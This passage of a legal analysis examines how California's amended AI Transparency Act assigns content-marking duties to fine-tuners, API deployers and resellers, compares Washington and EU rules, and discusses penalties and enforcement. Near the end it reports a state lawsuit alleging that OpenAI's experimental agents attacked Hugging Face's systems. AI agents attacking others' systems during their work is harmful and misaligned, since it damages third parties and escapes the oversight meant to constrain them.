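| Fine-tuner | Provider? | Licensee? | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small public image app on an open model | Yes | Yes | Marks, a verification tool, notice to any licensees |
| Adapter file published without the base model | Probably not | Yes | Nothing until it receives a notice |
| Internal company tool | No | Yes | Nothing until it receives a notice |
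| Public text-only model | Yes | Yes | No marks, but a short notice to its licensees |
| Public app on a model that the original provider trains, hosts and marks | Unclear | Yes | Possibly its own name in the mark and a link to a tool |

#### The pet portrait app

Two friends fine-tune an open-weight model on watercolors and run it on rented servers. Visitors upload a photograph of a pet and get back a painting. The friends control the server, so they can mark each file before a visitor downloads it and would have difficulty arguing that marking is infeasible. The mark must also indicate whether the system created or altered the content. "Altered" seems more accurate, since each painting starts from a visitor's photograph. Visitors who receive only pictures are users, so the friends do not have to send them a licensee notice. If the friends later offer the weights for download, they will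 need a licensee notice.

On the narrow reading, the friends might still be only licensees after a light fine-tune. They would then owe nothing under the Act until the original developer sent a notice.

#### The adapter

An illustrator might train an adapter that imitates their own style and post the file without the base model. Hosting sites could argue that an adapter alone is not a GenAI system, in which case the illustrator has not produced one. On that reading, the person who combines the adapter with the base model produces the system, usually on a home computer. If the public cannot access it there, neither person becomes a provider.

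The wording favors that reading, which would also exempt most of the celebrity models on Civitai from the provider rules. An illustrator who adds a demonstration page where visitors can generate pictures would not be exempt, because that page offers the public a complete system.

The illustrator is still a licensee of the base model. If the adapter suppresses a watermark in the base model's weights, the original developer could send a notice. The illustrator might reply that they have modified nothing because the weights are unchanged. Testing the adapter with the watermark's detector before posting it would be simpler.

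#### The insurer's slide generator

An insurance company that fine-tunes an image model so its staff can illustrate presentations is not a provider under the Act if the public cannot use the tool. This is true even if an employee puts one of the pictures in an advertisement, because provider status depends on who can use the system, not on who sees its output.

The insurer remains a licensee, and a notice would oblige it to repair the tool or stop using it. The licensee rule covers "using or making available" a system, which suggests that private use is enough. The insurer would therefore probably fail if it objected that a private system need not mark anything and so cannot be noncompliant.

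The boundary of "publicly accessible" is unclear. AB 2013 excludes a company's affiliates from "members of the public", but the Act has no such definition. A tool that anyone can sign up to use is surely public, but one that the insurer shares with 20 invited brokers may or may not be.

#### The practice questions

A tutor who fine-tunes a text model to write exam questions and posts the weights is a provider on the broad reading, but does not have to mark the model's text. Morgan Lewis reads the Act as imposing no requirements on text. A verification tool for this model would have to check for images, which the model cannot make, so a court is unlikely to require one. The duty to notify licensees arguably still applies, so a cautious tutor would include a sentence or two of notice beside the license. If the tutor turns the model into an app that reads the questions aloud in a synthetic voice,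 the app's audio will need marks.

#### The shoe brand

A shoe brand sends 300 product photographs to an image provider. The provider trains a custom version of its model, keeps it on its own servers and marks every file. The brand then opens a public page where customers design shoes. The image provider has the better claim to have produced the system because it did the training and holds the weights. But the brand chose the data and ordered the new version, so on a very broad reading both are providers.

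The dispute matters little as long as the marks are correct. The brand can ask the provider to identify the custom version and include both companies' names, and link to the provider's verification tool from its own page. The Act does not prevent a provider from having a supplier insert its marks. If only the brand's designers use the custom model, the brand is not a provider under any reading.

### Games and assistive technology

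The Act does not apply to a product that provides "exclusively non-user-generated videogames". SB 942 had also exempted television, streaming, movies and "interactive experiences". Early drafts of SB 1000 would have limited the exemption to games that could not produce highly realistic images. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author dropped that limit in June after negotiations with the industry. The enacted version exempts games, including realistic ones, but no longer exempts the other categories.

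A studio that fine-tunes a model to generate scenery inside its own game is exempt from marking that scenery. If players can prompt the model to design characters, the exemption's term "non-user-generated" fits the output less well, and the exemption may not apply. A studio that releases the fine-tuned model for fans to download no longer provides only a game. The maker of an interactive story app with generated pictures could have relied on the old wording, but now has to show that the app is a videogame.

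The Act also exempts systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" until 1 January 2029. Disability Rights California had asked for an exemption for assistive audio, warning the Assembly committee that marks could make a disabled person's own words look synthetic and reveal the disability. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's author worried that an outright exemption would help bad actors avoid disclosure. The final text makes the exemption temporary and sets a penalty of $50,000 for a provider that falsely claims it.

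This exemption can cover fine-tuned systems because the definition of assistive technology includes products that someone has "modified, or customized". For example, a speech therapist might fine-tune a general voice model on old recordings of a patient with ALS (a disease that can take away speech) so that the patient can speak through it. The modified system should qualify even though the original does not. While the exemption lasts, the modified system cannot be noncompliant, so the original developer would have no reason to send a notice about missing marks. If the therapist posts the same model as a general voice cloner, the exemption no longer applies.

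### What a small developer can feasibly do

SB 942 required the mark to carry its information to the extent "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 dropped "reasonable", the word that most naturally covered cost. An official could argue that marking is technically feasible whenever a suitable tool exists, even if it is inconvenient for one person to install. A small developer would answer that feasibility depends on what the developer can obtain, including a trusted signing certificate. The official's argument seems stronger for free software, while the developer's seems stronger for anything that requires another organization's approval.

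The duty applies "to the extent" that marking is feasible, so a developer that cannot make a permanent mark should still add a removable one. The standard may also rise as tools improve, so an excuse accepted in 2026 may not be accepted later. The findings at the start of SB 1000 describe provenance technology as "still developing" and call for marks that survive common changes "to the extent technically feasible over time".

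For a fine-tuner, the cost of marking should be compared with the cost of the fine-tuning, which may be very low. Senator Becker instead compares the cost of marking with the cost of developing a model, which someone else paid for. Adding a mark may be cheap, but the Act requires one that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, and Becker concedes that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough" to survive attacks or certain changes to a file.

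The software for signing metadata is free, and Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes open-source tools that developers can build into their products. The certificate that lets other software trust the signature is harder to get. According to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, until the end of 2025 developers could buy one from any certificate authority and ask to join an interim list of trusted signers. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. A new product must now pass a conformance and security evaluation before its developer applies for a certificate, and C2PA may also ask for technical evidence with the application. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, says developers must also complete legal onboarding and compares the full process to product certification.

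Another certificate company, SSL, acknowledges the problem in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*. It argues that the stricter program closes a real gap but asks who "gets left out when the bar goes up". Since June 2026 it has given away a basic one-year certificate with 2,500 trusted timestamps, or about seven a day, according to *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. The pet portrait app would use them all in nine days if it made 300 pictures a day and stamped each one. It could sign pictures without timestamps, but the signatures would be harder to validate once the certificate expired. Applicants must still pass the conformance program, the main obstacle, before they can get the free certificate.

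The Act may not require a trusted certificate. It requires a mark that is "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards", and the Content Authenticity Initiative lists the standard, the conformance program and the trust system as separate elements. A small developer could sign its files with the free tools, follow the format exactly and argue that this is enough. An official would reply that a record is hardly interoperable if standard checkers do not treat it as trusted. The developer's reading fits the wording better, but it would give the public a less useful mark.

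Watermarks need no outside approval. A fine-tuner who keeps the published FLUX.2 code may only have to turn on its watermarking option, but would still need to check that the watermark can point to the fine-tuner's own details and that a public tool can read it.

The organized objections to SB 1000 did not address most of this. GitHub's coalition wanted California to follow the European code of practice. GitHub says that code only requires open-source developers to tell downstream users about good practice in their documentation. That would have helped people who publish weights, but the coalition assumed that those who modify and deploy a model would have to mark its output. Kühn replied that the companies simply did not want to do more work for their users, and pointed out that GitHub had not named any system the law would keep off the market. That is a fair criticism of large companies,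 but it does not address the problem for a hobbyist with no compliance staff. The committees' lists of supporters and opponents include no group representing hobbyists.

Becker's claim holds up fairly well for someone who runs an app. The tools are mostly free, and a competent developer could probably add a basic mark in a few days, though a trusted certificate may take longer. The claim does not help someone who posts full weights, because nothing they can buy will stop others from using those weights to produce images without the mark. Small developers may find it easier to publish only an adapter or to block visitors from California, but neither would lead to more marks on the images people see.

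## What deployers owe when they leave the model unchanged

A business that builds on someone else's model without changing it probably owes nothing under the Act. The notice-and-cure procedure applies only to a licensee that "modified a licensed GenAI system", and a provider's duties apply only to someone who produced a system. Both phrases are vague enough to cover some deployers.

A property website might let sellers upload photographs of empty rooms. Its software sends each photograph through an API to another company's image model, which returns a picture of the same room with furniture in it. The software then shrinks the file and publishes it in the listing. The website's owner has never trained a model and has no copy of one.

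### Whether API access is a license

The enacted text, as CalMatters publishes it, does not define "license" or "licensee". On the broad reading, a license is permission to use the system, which an API customer gets by accepting the provider's terms. SB 1000 supports this reading because it lets a provider terminate a licensee's "authorization to use the GenAI system", which a provider does when it closes an API account.

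On the narrow reading, an API customer buys a service. The property website sends in a photograph and gets a picture back, much as a print shop's customer gets prints without a license to the printing press. The rest of the procedure fits this reading better, since it works only if a licensee can repair the system or stop offering "a copy or modified version" of it, and the website can do neither.

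The broad reading seems slightly stronger, because companies commonly license access to hosted software as well as copies of it. It need not make everyone who types a prompt a licensee, since the Act has a separate word, "user", for them. The choice of reading makes little practical difference to a provider. If API customers are licensees, the provider has to tell them about their obligations when they sign up, and a short paragraph in the API terms should be enough.

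An API might also have a setting that turns the marks off. Choosing a setting the provider offers hardly modifies the system, so the customer would probably be safe. The provider would not be, because its system would be creating unmarked images on its own servers.

#### Resellers

Many deployers get a model from a reseller. A reseller that runs the developer's weights on its own servers is a licensee on either reading. If the reseller drops the marking step, every app it supplies may publish unmarked images. Once the developer learns of this, it must end the reseller's authorization or send the reseller a notice, and the apps could lose their image service within days even though their deployers changed nothing.

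It is unclear whether anyone has to tell app developers about the Act beforehand. The duty to inform licensees falls on a covered provider that licenses "its GenAI system", and a company that resells another company's model may not be a provider. However, the reseller usually writes the software that runs the model. If that software is part of the GenAI system, the reseller has arguably coded part of the system and become a provider. An official who treats dropping the marking step as a modification must read "system" this broadly, and would then have difficulty denying that the reseller is a provider.

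A deployer can avoid some of this uncertainty with a contract that requires the reseller to deliver marked files, pass on any notice of noncompliance at once, and give warning before switching the service off.

### Whether the app is a GenAI system of its own

If the property website's tool is itself a GenAI system, the website is a provider and has had to mark its images since 30 September.

The Act's definitions give this broad reading some support. The tool as a whole generates synthetic content. The website's engineers coded the tool, and a person who "codes" a GenAI system is a provider. SB 1000 also refers to "the user interface of the covered provider's GenAI system", which suggests that a system can include the interface as well as the model.

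The narrow reading relies on another part of the definition, under which the output must resemble "the system's training data", because the website's code has no training data of its own. The broad reading would also give each picture two providers, and both would have to put their names in the mark and offer a verification tool. The Senate's privacy committee, when explaining why the bill dropped the user threshold, mentioned people who download and modify open-source systems, not people who call an API.

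The narrow reading is more convincing for an app that only forwards a request and displays the result, but becomes less convincing as the deployer adds more. An advertising tool might use one company's model to write a script, a second company's to read it aloud and a third's to generate the pictures, then join the parts with its own software. No single supplier's system created the finished advertisement, and joining the parts may have removed their metadata. A court would have good reason to treat the company that assembled the tool as the producer of the whole system.

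A deployer that is unsure whether a provider's duties apply to it can meet most of them with little effort. It can keep its supplier's marks, link to the supplier's verification tool, and ask the supplier to include the deployer's name in the marks. If the supplier refuses, the deployer can add its own signed record to the finished file.

#### White-label products

Under California's test, the provider of a white-label product is the company that produced the system, regardless of whose name is on it. A brand owner that only chose a logo and a color scheme is therefore not the provider.

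The mark therefore has to convey the maker's name, even if the two companies agreed to keep their arrangement confidential. Anyone who checks a picture with a verification tool could learn who supplied the model. From January 2027, large online platforms must also let people inspect such information where it follows a recognized standard. This could be an unwelcome surprise for brand owners like those in the Maastricht survey that did not name the model behind their product.

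The brand owner could ask the maker to put the brand's name in the mark instead of the maker's. That would satisfy the Act only if the brand owner is also a provider, for example because it designed the product and paid the maker to build it, so including both names is safer.

### Changing the file rather than the system

Even if the property website's supplier marks every picture correctly, the website may remove the metadata when it shrinks the file. Becker acknowledged this weakness in a statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listing file compression and file type conversion among the changes that some marks cannot yet withstand.

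Shrinking the file probably does not count as modifying a licensed system. The supplier's model and marking software work as before, and the file was already marked when it left the supplier's server. The Assembly committee also deliberately limited the 2024 licensee rule to changes to the system.

An official could best answer by arguing that the website is itself a provider. A provider has to include a mark in the content its system creates, and an app that deletes the mark before anyone sees the picture has not really included one. The official could also argue that the website's tool and the supplier's model form one system, which now publishes only unmarked pictures. That argument is weaker because the procedure concerns a *licensed* system, and the supplier licensed only its own part.

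The exception for minor modifications excuses some edits from needing a mark, but it does not address the removal of an existing mark.

If the website is neither a provider nor a modifier, it could strip the marks on purpose without violating the Act. The supplier may face more legal risk, since its marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". A supplier that relies on metadata alone knows that ordinary websites will remove it. An invisible watermark that survives compression would protect the supplier better than any warning to its customers.

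#### The stricter rule for large platforms

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must not "knowingly strip" certain provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload or that the platforms distribute, as far as compliance is technically feasible. This duty, which AB 853 added as section 22757.3.1, does not apply to deployers. A platform would probably violate it if its engineers knew that their compression software deleted Content Credentials and could prevent it.

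The ban protects only data and signatures that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, so it may not cover a company's proprietary watermark. Platforms can still remove information that could identify a particular user.

A large online platform is a public-facing social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform, or a stand-alone search engine, that distributes content to people who did not help create it and had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. Even a popular property website does not fit this description well. An image generator with a public gallery, where people follow each other and comment on pictures, could fit it once it has enough users. It would then have to preserve the marks in its gallery even if it was not a provider.

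The platform rule makes it harder to argue that the licensee rule covers file changes. In 2025 the legislature directly banned stripping marks, but only for large platforms. When it rewrote the licensee rule a year later, it did not include a similar ban, so a court would probably infer that deployers are free to change their files.

If the property website removes the metadata before a seller posts the picture on a social network, the network has no metadata to detect or preserve. Possibly nobody has violated the Act, because the supplier marked the file, the website did not modify the system, and the network did not remove anything. A person looking at the post still gets no information about where the picture came from, unless a watermark survived and they know which company's detection tool to try.

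### What contract terms can still do

SB 1000 no longer requires providers to put marking terms in their licenses, but contracts can still cover files, which the Act mostly doesn't cover. A provider can forbid its customers to remove marks from what they publish and suspend the account of any customer that does, without having to prove that the customer modified a system.

A general promise to obey the law is much less useful. Under Black Forest Labs' non-commercial license, for example, users must make only the disclosures that applicable law requires. The Act requires no disclosures from a deployer that is not a provider, so the clause affects that deployer only when another law applies, such as California's rule on AI-altered campaign advertisements or the European rule that some users must label deepfakes.

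European rules are now pushing providers toward more specific terms. The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content addresses the removal of marks, but law firms disagree about how strict it is. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* says the code requires providers to prohibit removal and tampering in their acceptable use policies. PLMJ describes the ban as a recommendation aimed at intentional removal.

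Slaughter and May's reading seems more likely, because the code's table of contents labels several measures "optional" but not the measure called "Non-removal of markings". However, a compulsory measure can still include optional parts.

About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. That figure includes companies that only use AI, so the number of providers is smaller. A provider with customers in both Europe and North America may well use the same policy for all of them. Californian deployers would then have to follow a rule that their legislature did not write.

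A ban on intentional removal would not clearly cover the property website if its engineers didn't know that shrinking a picture deletes the metadata. A provider that wants to prevent accidental loss has to require more, such as a check that published files still contain the marks. It also needs to make resellers pass the term on to their customers, since it may have no contract with the company that runs the app.

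Deployers also need promises from their suppliers. OpenAI tells customers who use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud that watermark coverage varies, so a deployer that has promised its own clients marked images should check whether the images it receives will be marked. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* advises companies that rely on a supplier's marks in Europe to obtain warranties and evidence that the marks are present, lasting and compliant. The same warranties and evidence would help a Californian deployer that turned out to count as a provider.

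The effect of contract terms depends on the provider's willingness to enforce them, and a provider may ignore missing metadata on the website of a customer that pays well.

### Washington State dropped the revocation rule

Washington started from California's 2024 law but ended with something much narrower. The original version of HB 1170 copied the contract term and the duty to revoke a license within 96 hours. A later House version still required providers to revoke the license of anyone who disabled the marks, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report*.

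The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which the governor approved on 24 March and which takes effect on 1 February 2027, has no rule on licensees. It contains no compulsory license terms and no revocation or notice procedure, and it excludes "any business-to-business uses, sales, licensing, or distribution" of generative AI systems. TechNet asked California for a similar exemption three months later and did not get one.

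At a Senate hearing on 20 February, opponents called the House bill unworkable and said its revised language created ambiguity for deployers, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* (2026). Four days later, a Senate committee rewrote the bill, removing the verification tool and the latent disclosure requirements. The Washington Technology Industry Association, which had testified against the House bill, and TechNet both supported the rewritten bill on 27 February.

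Washington kept the threshold that California removed. Its law covers only systems that have over a million monthly users and are accessible "to consumers for personal use". The Senate report describes these as users in Washington, but the enacted text does not specify where they must be. Summit Law Group's *What lawyers and AI companies need to know about Washington's HB 1170* adds that it is unclear how to count users across several products from one company.

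If the property website has 50,000 users, Washington's law does not apply to it. Its supplier may be a large provider, but the website uses the supplier's API as one business dealing with another, so the most natural reading of the law's exemption is that the supplier does not have to mark the website's pictures either. A narrower reading is that the exemption covers only the dealings between the two companies, and the supplier must still mark everything its consumer system creates, whoever requested it. The word "uses" in the exemption favors the first reading.

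By contrast, if building an app counts as producing a system, the maker of a wrapper with two million users among the public would have to mark the app's pictures while its supplier remained exempt. Whether it counts is as unclear here as in California, because the statute uses the same verbs, "creates, codes, or otherwise produces". Summit Law Group considers the law's exceptions narrow and finds that it broadly aligns with SB 942, but neither description fits well for companies that supply a model to others or build on another company's model.

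Washington's requirements for the mark itself are also weaker. A provider satisfies the duty to make the mark difficult to remove by using a commonly supported standard, such as C2PA. The provider would therefore comply even if the metadata disappeared when a website converted the file.

### Europe puts the duty on the company whose name is on the product

The property website would face much stricter rules under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal activity. A company that offers the public an AI tool under its own name is usually a "provider", even if another company made the model.

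The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. One of the Commission's examples is a company that offers an image generator under its own brand. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning. But they make it hard for the website and the white-label brand owner to argue that marking is the supplier's job.

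A company that supplies only a model is in nearly the opposite position from its counterpart in California. Article 50 applies to AI systems and does not expressly cover general-purpose models, so the Commission only encourages such a company to build in marks. If the company also offers its own complete image generator, it must mark that system's output.

The website may use its supplier's marks, but it remains responsible for showing that they comply. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach. If the website signed the code and then stripped the metadata while shrinking its pictures, they would carry only one of the two marks the code requires.

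EU law exempts some simple edits, and the Commission's examples include format conversion and technical compression. The exemption probably would not help the website, because it covers only AI that makes minor changes to existing content. The Commission's examples of changes that need a mark include inserting objects into a picture in a way that alters its meaning. A picture of a room full of furniture that does not exist fits that description, even if the picture is later compressed.

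**Visible labels.** An estate agent who uses the tool to advertise a flat is a deployer under EU law, and must visibly label the picture if it is a deepfake. The definition covers objects and places as well as people. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the Commission treats an advertising image as a deepfake if AI makes the product look better than it really is. A furnished picture that hides damp on the wall would surely qualify, and one that hides no defects might too. California's AI Transparency Act requires no visible label from either the website or the agent, but AB 723 of 2025, a separate California law on property advertising, requires real estate agents to place a conspicuous disclosure on or next to digitally altered images, including those with added furniture.

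The EU's exemption for business systems is much narrower than Washington's. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and user's organizations may see it, and the company must not intend to share it outside. The exemption could cover engineering drawings for a factory but not the property website's pictures.

California will prohibit large platforms from knowingly removing marks, while the Commission encourages online platforms to preserve them but does not read Article 50 as requiring it.

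Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, so that grace period has just ended. Fines can reach the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a website with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000.

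The table shows how the three sets of rules would probably treat the property website, assuming it has 50,000 users and is not a provider in California.

| | California | Washington, from February 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ensure that the pictures carry marks? | The supplier | Probably nobody | The website |
| May the website strip metadata when it shrinks a file? | Yes, unless its contract forbids it | Yes, unless its contract forbids it | Only if the remaining marks still comply |
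| Must the supplier act if the website strips the marks? | No | No | No |
| Must anyone add a visible label? | Not under the Act, but AB 723 requires a disclosure from real estate agents who advertise with the picture | Not under HB 1170 | The professional user, if the picture is a deepfake |

A website that operates in all three places can follow the European rule everywhere by adding its signed record after the last step that changes the file. The file's metadata would then name the website, which would also help if a California court decided that wrappers are GenAI systems.

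## Penalties, reports to the Attorney General and events since September 2026

Under section 22757.4 of the enacted text published by CalMatters, a violator of the Act owes $5,000 per violation. Unlike Europe, California does not limit fines for small companies according to their turnover. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty. A plaintiff who wins also recovers legal fees, but the section does not give a winning defendant that right.

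Covered providers, large online platforms and camera makers face a separate $5,000 penalty for each day in violation. The amount is fixed, so a judge seems to have little room to reduce it for a hobbyist. If the friends who run the pet portrait app had never added marks, they would owe $335,000 for the 67 days from 30 September through 5 December 2026.

An official might try to count every unmarked picture as a separate violation, since the Act requires a mark in "any" image. At 300 pictures a day, the app would then owe $1.5 million a day. A court would probably reject this count because the Act treats each day in violation as one violation. Constitutional limits on excessive fines would be a further obstacle.

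The separate $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming that a system is assistive technology also applies daily. This penalty expires on 1 January 2029, but the ban on false claims remains. Because section 22757.4 excludes those claims from the ordinary penalty, officials could penalize a false claim under the Act from 2029 only if it also broke another rule. That might happen if the provider put the claim in its marks, which must by then convey whether the system is assistive.

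### A licensee that ignores a notice

Suppose the greeting-card company receives a notice but keeps selling unmarked cards and sends the provider no report. It has clearly broken its duty under section 22757.3(b), but what it owes is less clear.

The penalty applies to "a violator of this chapter", which seems broad enough to include a licensee. The California Legislature introduced that phrase in AB 853, but the penalty probably did not apply to licensees as long as a separate clause allowed officials to seek an injunction against them.

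SB 1000 deleted that clause, which was the basis of the best argument for exempting licensees from the penalty. If licensees were exempt, the Act would require providers to report them to the Attorney General, who would have no remedy against them. A licensee that ignores a notice therefore probably owes $5,000.

The Act leaves licensees off its list of those who commit a new violation each day. This omission more likely means that their penalty does not grow daily than that the legislature never meant to fine them. Hosting sites are also missing from the list, and the penalty is the Act's only remedy against those sites.

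The card company broke its duty to repair the system or stop and its duty to report, so an official could ask for $10,000. A second notice would create the same duties again, which might add to the total. The table compares the company with other violators.

| Violation | Likely count | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider sends a notice ten days late | 10 days | Up to $50,000 |
| Card company ignores one notice for 30 days | 1 or 2 violations | $5,000 or $10,000 |
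| Public image app, whose owner is also a provider, runs without marks for 30 days | 30 days | $150,000 |
| From 2027, hosting site knowingly offers one unmarked model for 30 days | 1 violation, unless a court counts downloads | $5,000 |

A provider that reacts late could owe ten times as much as a licensee that removed the marks and refused to restore them, which is hard to justify. A profitable licensee might decide that paying the $5,000 penalty is cheaper than fixing the problem, though it would also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, which could easily exceed the penalty. The imbalance matters less for fine-tuners with public products, because they are probably providers themselves and would owe the daily penalty.

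### Whether officials can still get an injunction

A $5,000 penalty may not stop the company from using the system. Officials need a court order to do that, and the Act no longer provides for one.

They could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, so ignoring a notice should qualify. Section 17203, in the California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023), lets courts issue an injunction against anyone who engages in unfair competition. Section 17205, added in 1977, makes the UCL's remedies available in addition to those in other state laws, unless a law expressly provides otherwise.

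State lawyers already use the UCL alongside narrower laws. In the California Department of Justice's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, for example, the Attorney General and San Francisco's City Attorney rely on both the UCL and two sections of the Civil Code. Officials can also use the UCL to enforce a law that has no enforcement clause of its own. AB 2013, the state's law on documenting training data, has no such clause, and the law firm Cooley (2024) reports that, according to the legislative commentary, officials are expected to enforce it through the UCL.

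The card company would answer that the legislature considered allowing injunctions against licensees, enacted that remedy and then removed it, so officials should not be able to obtain one through the UCL.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to avoid a legislative bar on a claim. However, the other statute must actually bar the claim, not merely fail to provide for it. SB 1000 does not expressly forbid an injunction.

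The second case is closer to the card company's. Customers sued Bank of America under the UCL for breaking a federal law on disclosures to savers, after Congress had repealed the provision that let people sue for damages under that law. According to the legal database Justia, the lower courts took the repeal as a sign that Congress wanted no private lawsuits. The California Supreme Court disagreed, but its decision in *Rose v. Bank of America* (Corrigan, 2013) relied partly on a clause that Congress had left in place, which preserved state laws consistent with the federal one.

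The Act has no such clause, so the company could argue that the Bank of America decision does not help the state. The law firm Seyfarth reads the decision as favorable to defendants on the general question, with the customers winning under an exception. Still, the officials' position seems stronger, because the case was about whether private customers could sue at all, while the Act expressly allows officials to sue and leaves only the remedy in doubt. The legislature may also have deleted the old clause simply because SB 1000 abolished the duty it enforced, which was to stop after revocation.

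The UCL covers business practices, so it may not apply to a hobbyist who alters a model. An "unlawful" claim also requires a violation of law, so it would probably fail if the provider had ended the card company's authorization without sending a notice. Officials could call the unmarked cards unfair or fraudulent instead, but would then have to prove more than a missing mark.

The UCL would also let more plaintiffs sue. It authorizes district attorneys to sue, although the legislature removed them from the licensee clause in 2024. It also allows private lawsuits by people who have lost money or property, which the Act does not. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found only one bill in its review of the session, on children and companion chatbots, that gave individuals a right to sue. A rival card company that pays to mark its own products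 might sue under the UCL, but it would have difficulty proving that it lost sales because someone else's cards had no marks.

### Lawsuits over the old rules

Under SB 1000, any lawsuit that officials filed under section 22757.4 between 2 August and 30 September 2026 "shall not be maintained" if the alleged conduct would not violate the Act as amended.

A lawsuit against a large provider for failing to offer users a visible label would end, because the Act no longer requires one. A lawsuit over a license without the old marking term would also end. An injunction case against a licensee that kept using a system after revocation would probably end too, since only a notice now creates a duty to stop. But lawsuits could continue against a large provider for publishing unmarked images and against a provider that knew about a licensee's violation and did nothing.

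A provider that warned a licensee within 72 hours in August, but did not revoke the license, is a harder case. It acted much as SB 1000 now allows, but a valid notice must mention the duty to report to the Attorney General. An August warning probably did not, because the duty did not yet exist. Read literally, the clause would let the lawsuit continue because of this omission. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the provider's conduct, rather than the exact wording of its warning, would be lawful today.

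The clause covers only lawsuits filed before SB 1000 took effect. An official who waited until October to sue over a missing visible label in August could argue that the clause does not apply. That reading would leave the provider worse off than if the official had sued promptly, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted. California courts also generally treat the repeal of a statutory penalty as ending claims that depend on it, unless the legislature preserves them. A UCL lawsuit over the same conduct would raise a similar problem, because the clause mentions only lawsuits "under this section".

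### The Attorney General's reporting channel

Section 22757.3(c) requires the Attorney General to set up a way for providers to submit their reports about licensees. It sets no deadline and does not specify what a report must contain.

Providers may have needed the channel almost immediately. If a provider sent a notice on 3 October about a violation it already knew of and the licensee did not answer, the provider had to report the violation from 7 October.

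News coverage up to 6 December 2026 shows no sign of a reporting channel, official guidance or enforcement under the Act, although the Attorney General could have set up a channel without publicity. The website menu on the California Department of Justice's mid-November press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), includes a data breach form for businesses but no form for reports under the Act.

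The provider's duty to report does not depend on the channel. A provider making a report should write to the Attorney General's office and keep proof of the date. The letter should ideally identify the licensee and the system, describe the fault, and include the notice and any reply.

The legislature provided no new money for this work. The last Senate analysis lists no appropriation, and the Assembly forecast minor costs before the bill included the reporting duty. An email address and a web form would cost little, but investigating the reports would cost more, especially where the licensee is abroad or the provider knows only a username.

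SB 1000 also does not address whether reports are confidential. By contrast, SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Those reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In a report under SB 1000, a provider names a customer and accuses it of breaking the law, so a journalist or competitor might well ask for a copy. The general exemption for complaints to the Attorney General may cover the report, but a provider cannot promise customers that it will stay confidential.

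### Whether providers will report their customers

Providers seem likely to make few useful reports to the Attorney General, because they can avoid reporting by ending the licensee's authorization or by helping an important customer restore the marks before the 96 hours run out. Helping the customer would benefit the public, since the marks would be restored without official involvement.

Providers are most likely to report licensees that never answer, such as anonymous uploaders and small companies abroad. A provider loses no business by reporting them, and a large open-weight developer could automate the whole process. But California officials would also find these licensees the hardest to reach.

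Reporting has risks for the provider too. The report shows when the provider learned of the violation and when it sent the notice, so a provider that missed its own deadline would draw attention to a delay that carries a daily penalty. Officials may also ask whether the original marks were good enough.

If the provider does not report a notice it sent, officials may never learn of it. Under SB 1000, only the provider and the licensee have to know about the notice, and both may prefer that it go unreported. By contrast, a company that suffers a data breach usually has to tell the people affected, so it has little to gain by hiding the breach from the Attorney General.

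The Attorney General's dispute with OpenAI is another reason not to expect companies to be open. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about security incidents mainly with public information and redacted messages. Those incidents were the company's own failures, which it has more reason to conceal than a customer's. But if the allegations are true, a company that answers subpoenas this way seems unlikely to be eager to volunteer reports.

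The threat of a report may influence licensees more than the reports themselves. Every valid notice has to mention the Attorney General, and a company with lawyers will probably take such a notice more seriously than an ordinary complaint from its supplier.

### The state's other AI cases

Attorney General Rob Bonta has shown he is willing to sue AI companies. On the day SB 1000 became law, his office said it would "more broadly monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws" (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

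In that lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July and that the company had misled the public about its safeguards. The state is suing under the UCL and public nuisance law, and is asking for an injunction and civil penalties. Although the lawsuit does not concern marks on AI content, its use of the UCL offers a model, not yet tested in court, for a UCL case against a licensee.

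The OpenAI case may also leave the department less time to enforce the Act. The complaint lists eight state lawyers, five of them deputy attorneys general, while the department had estimated needing only two deputies to enforce all of AB 853. The department is unlikely to prioritize a missing mark on a greeting card over a cyberattack. City attorneys and county counsel can sue without waiting for the Attorney General, but they do not receive the providers' reports under the Act.

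### Constitutional and federal risks

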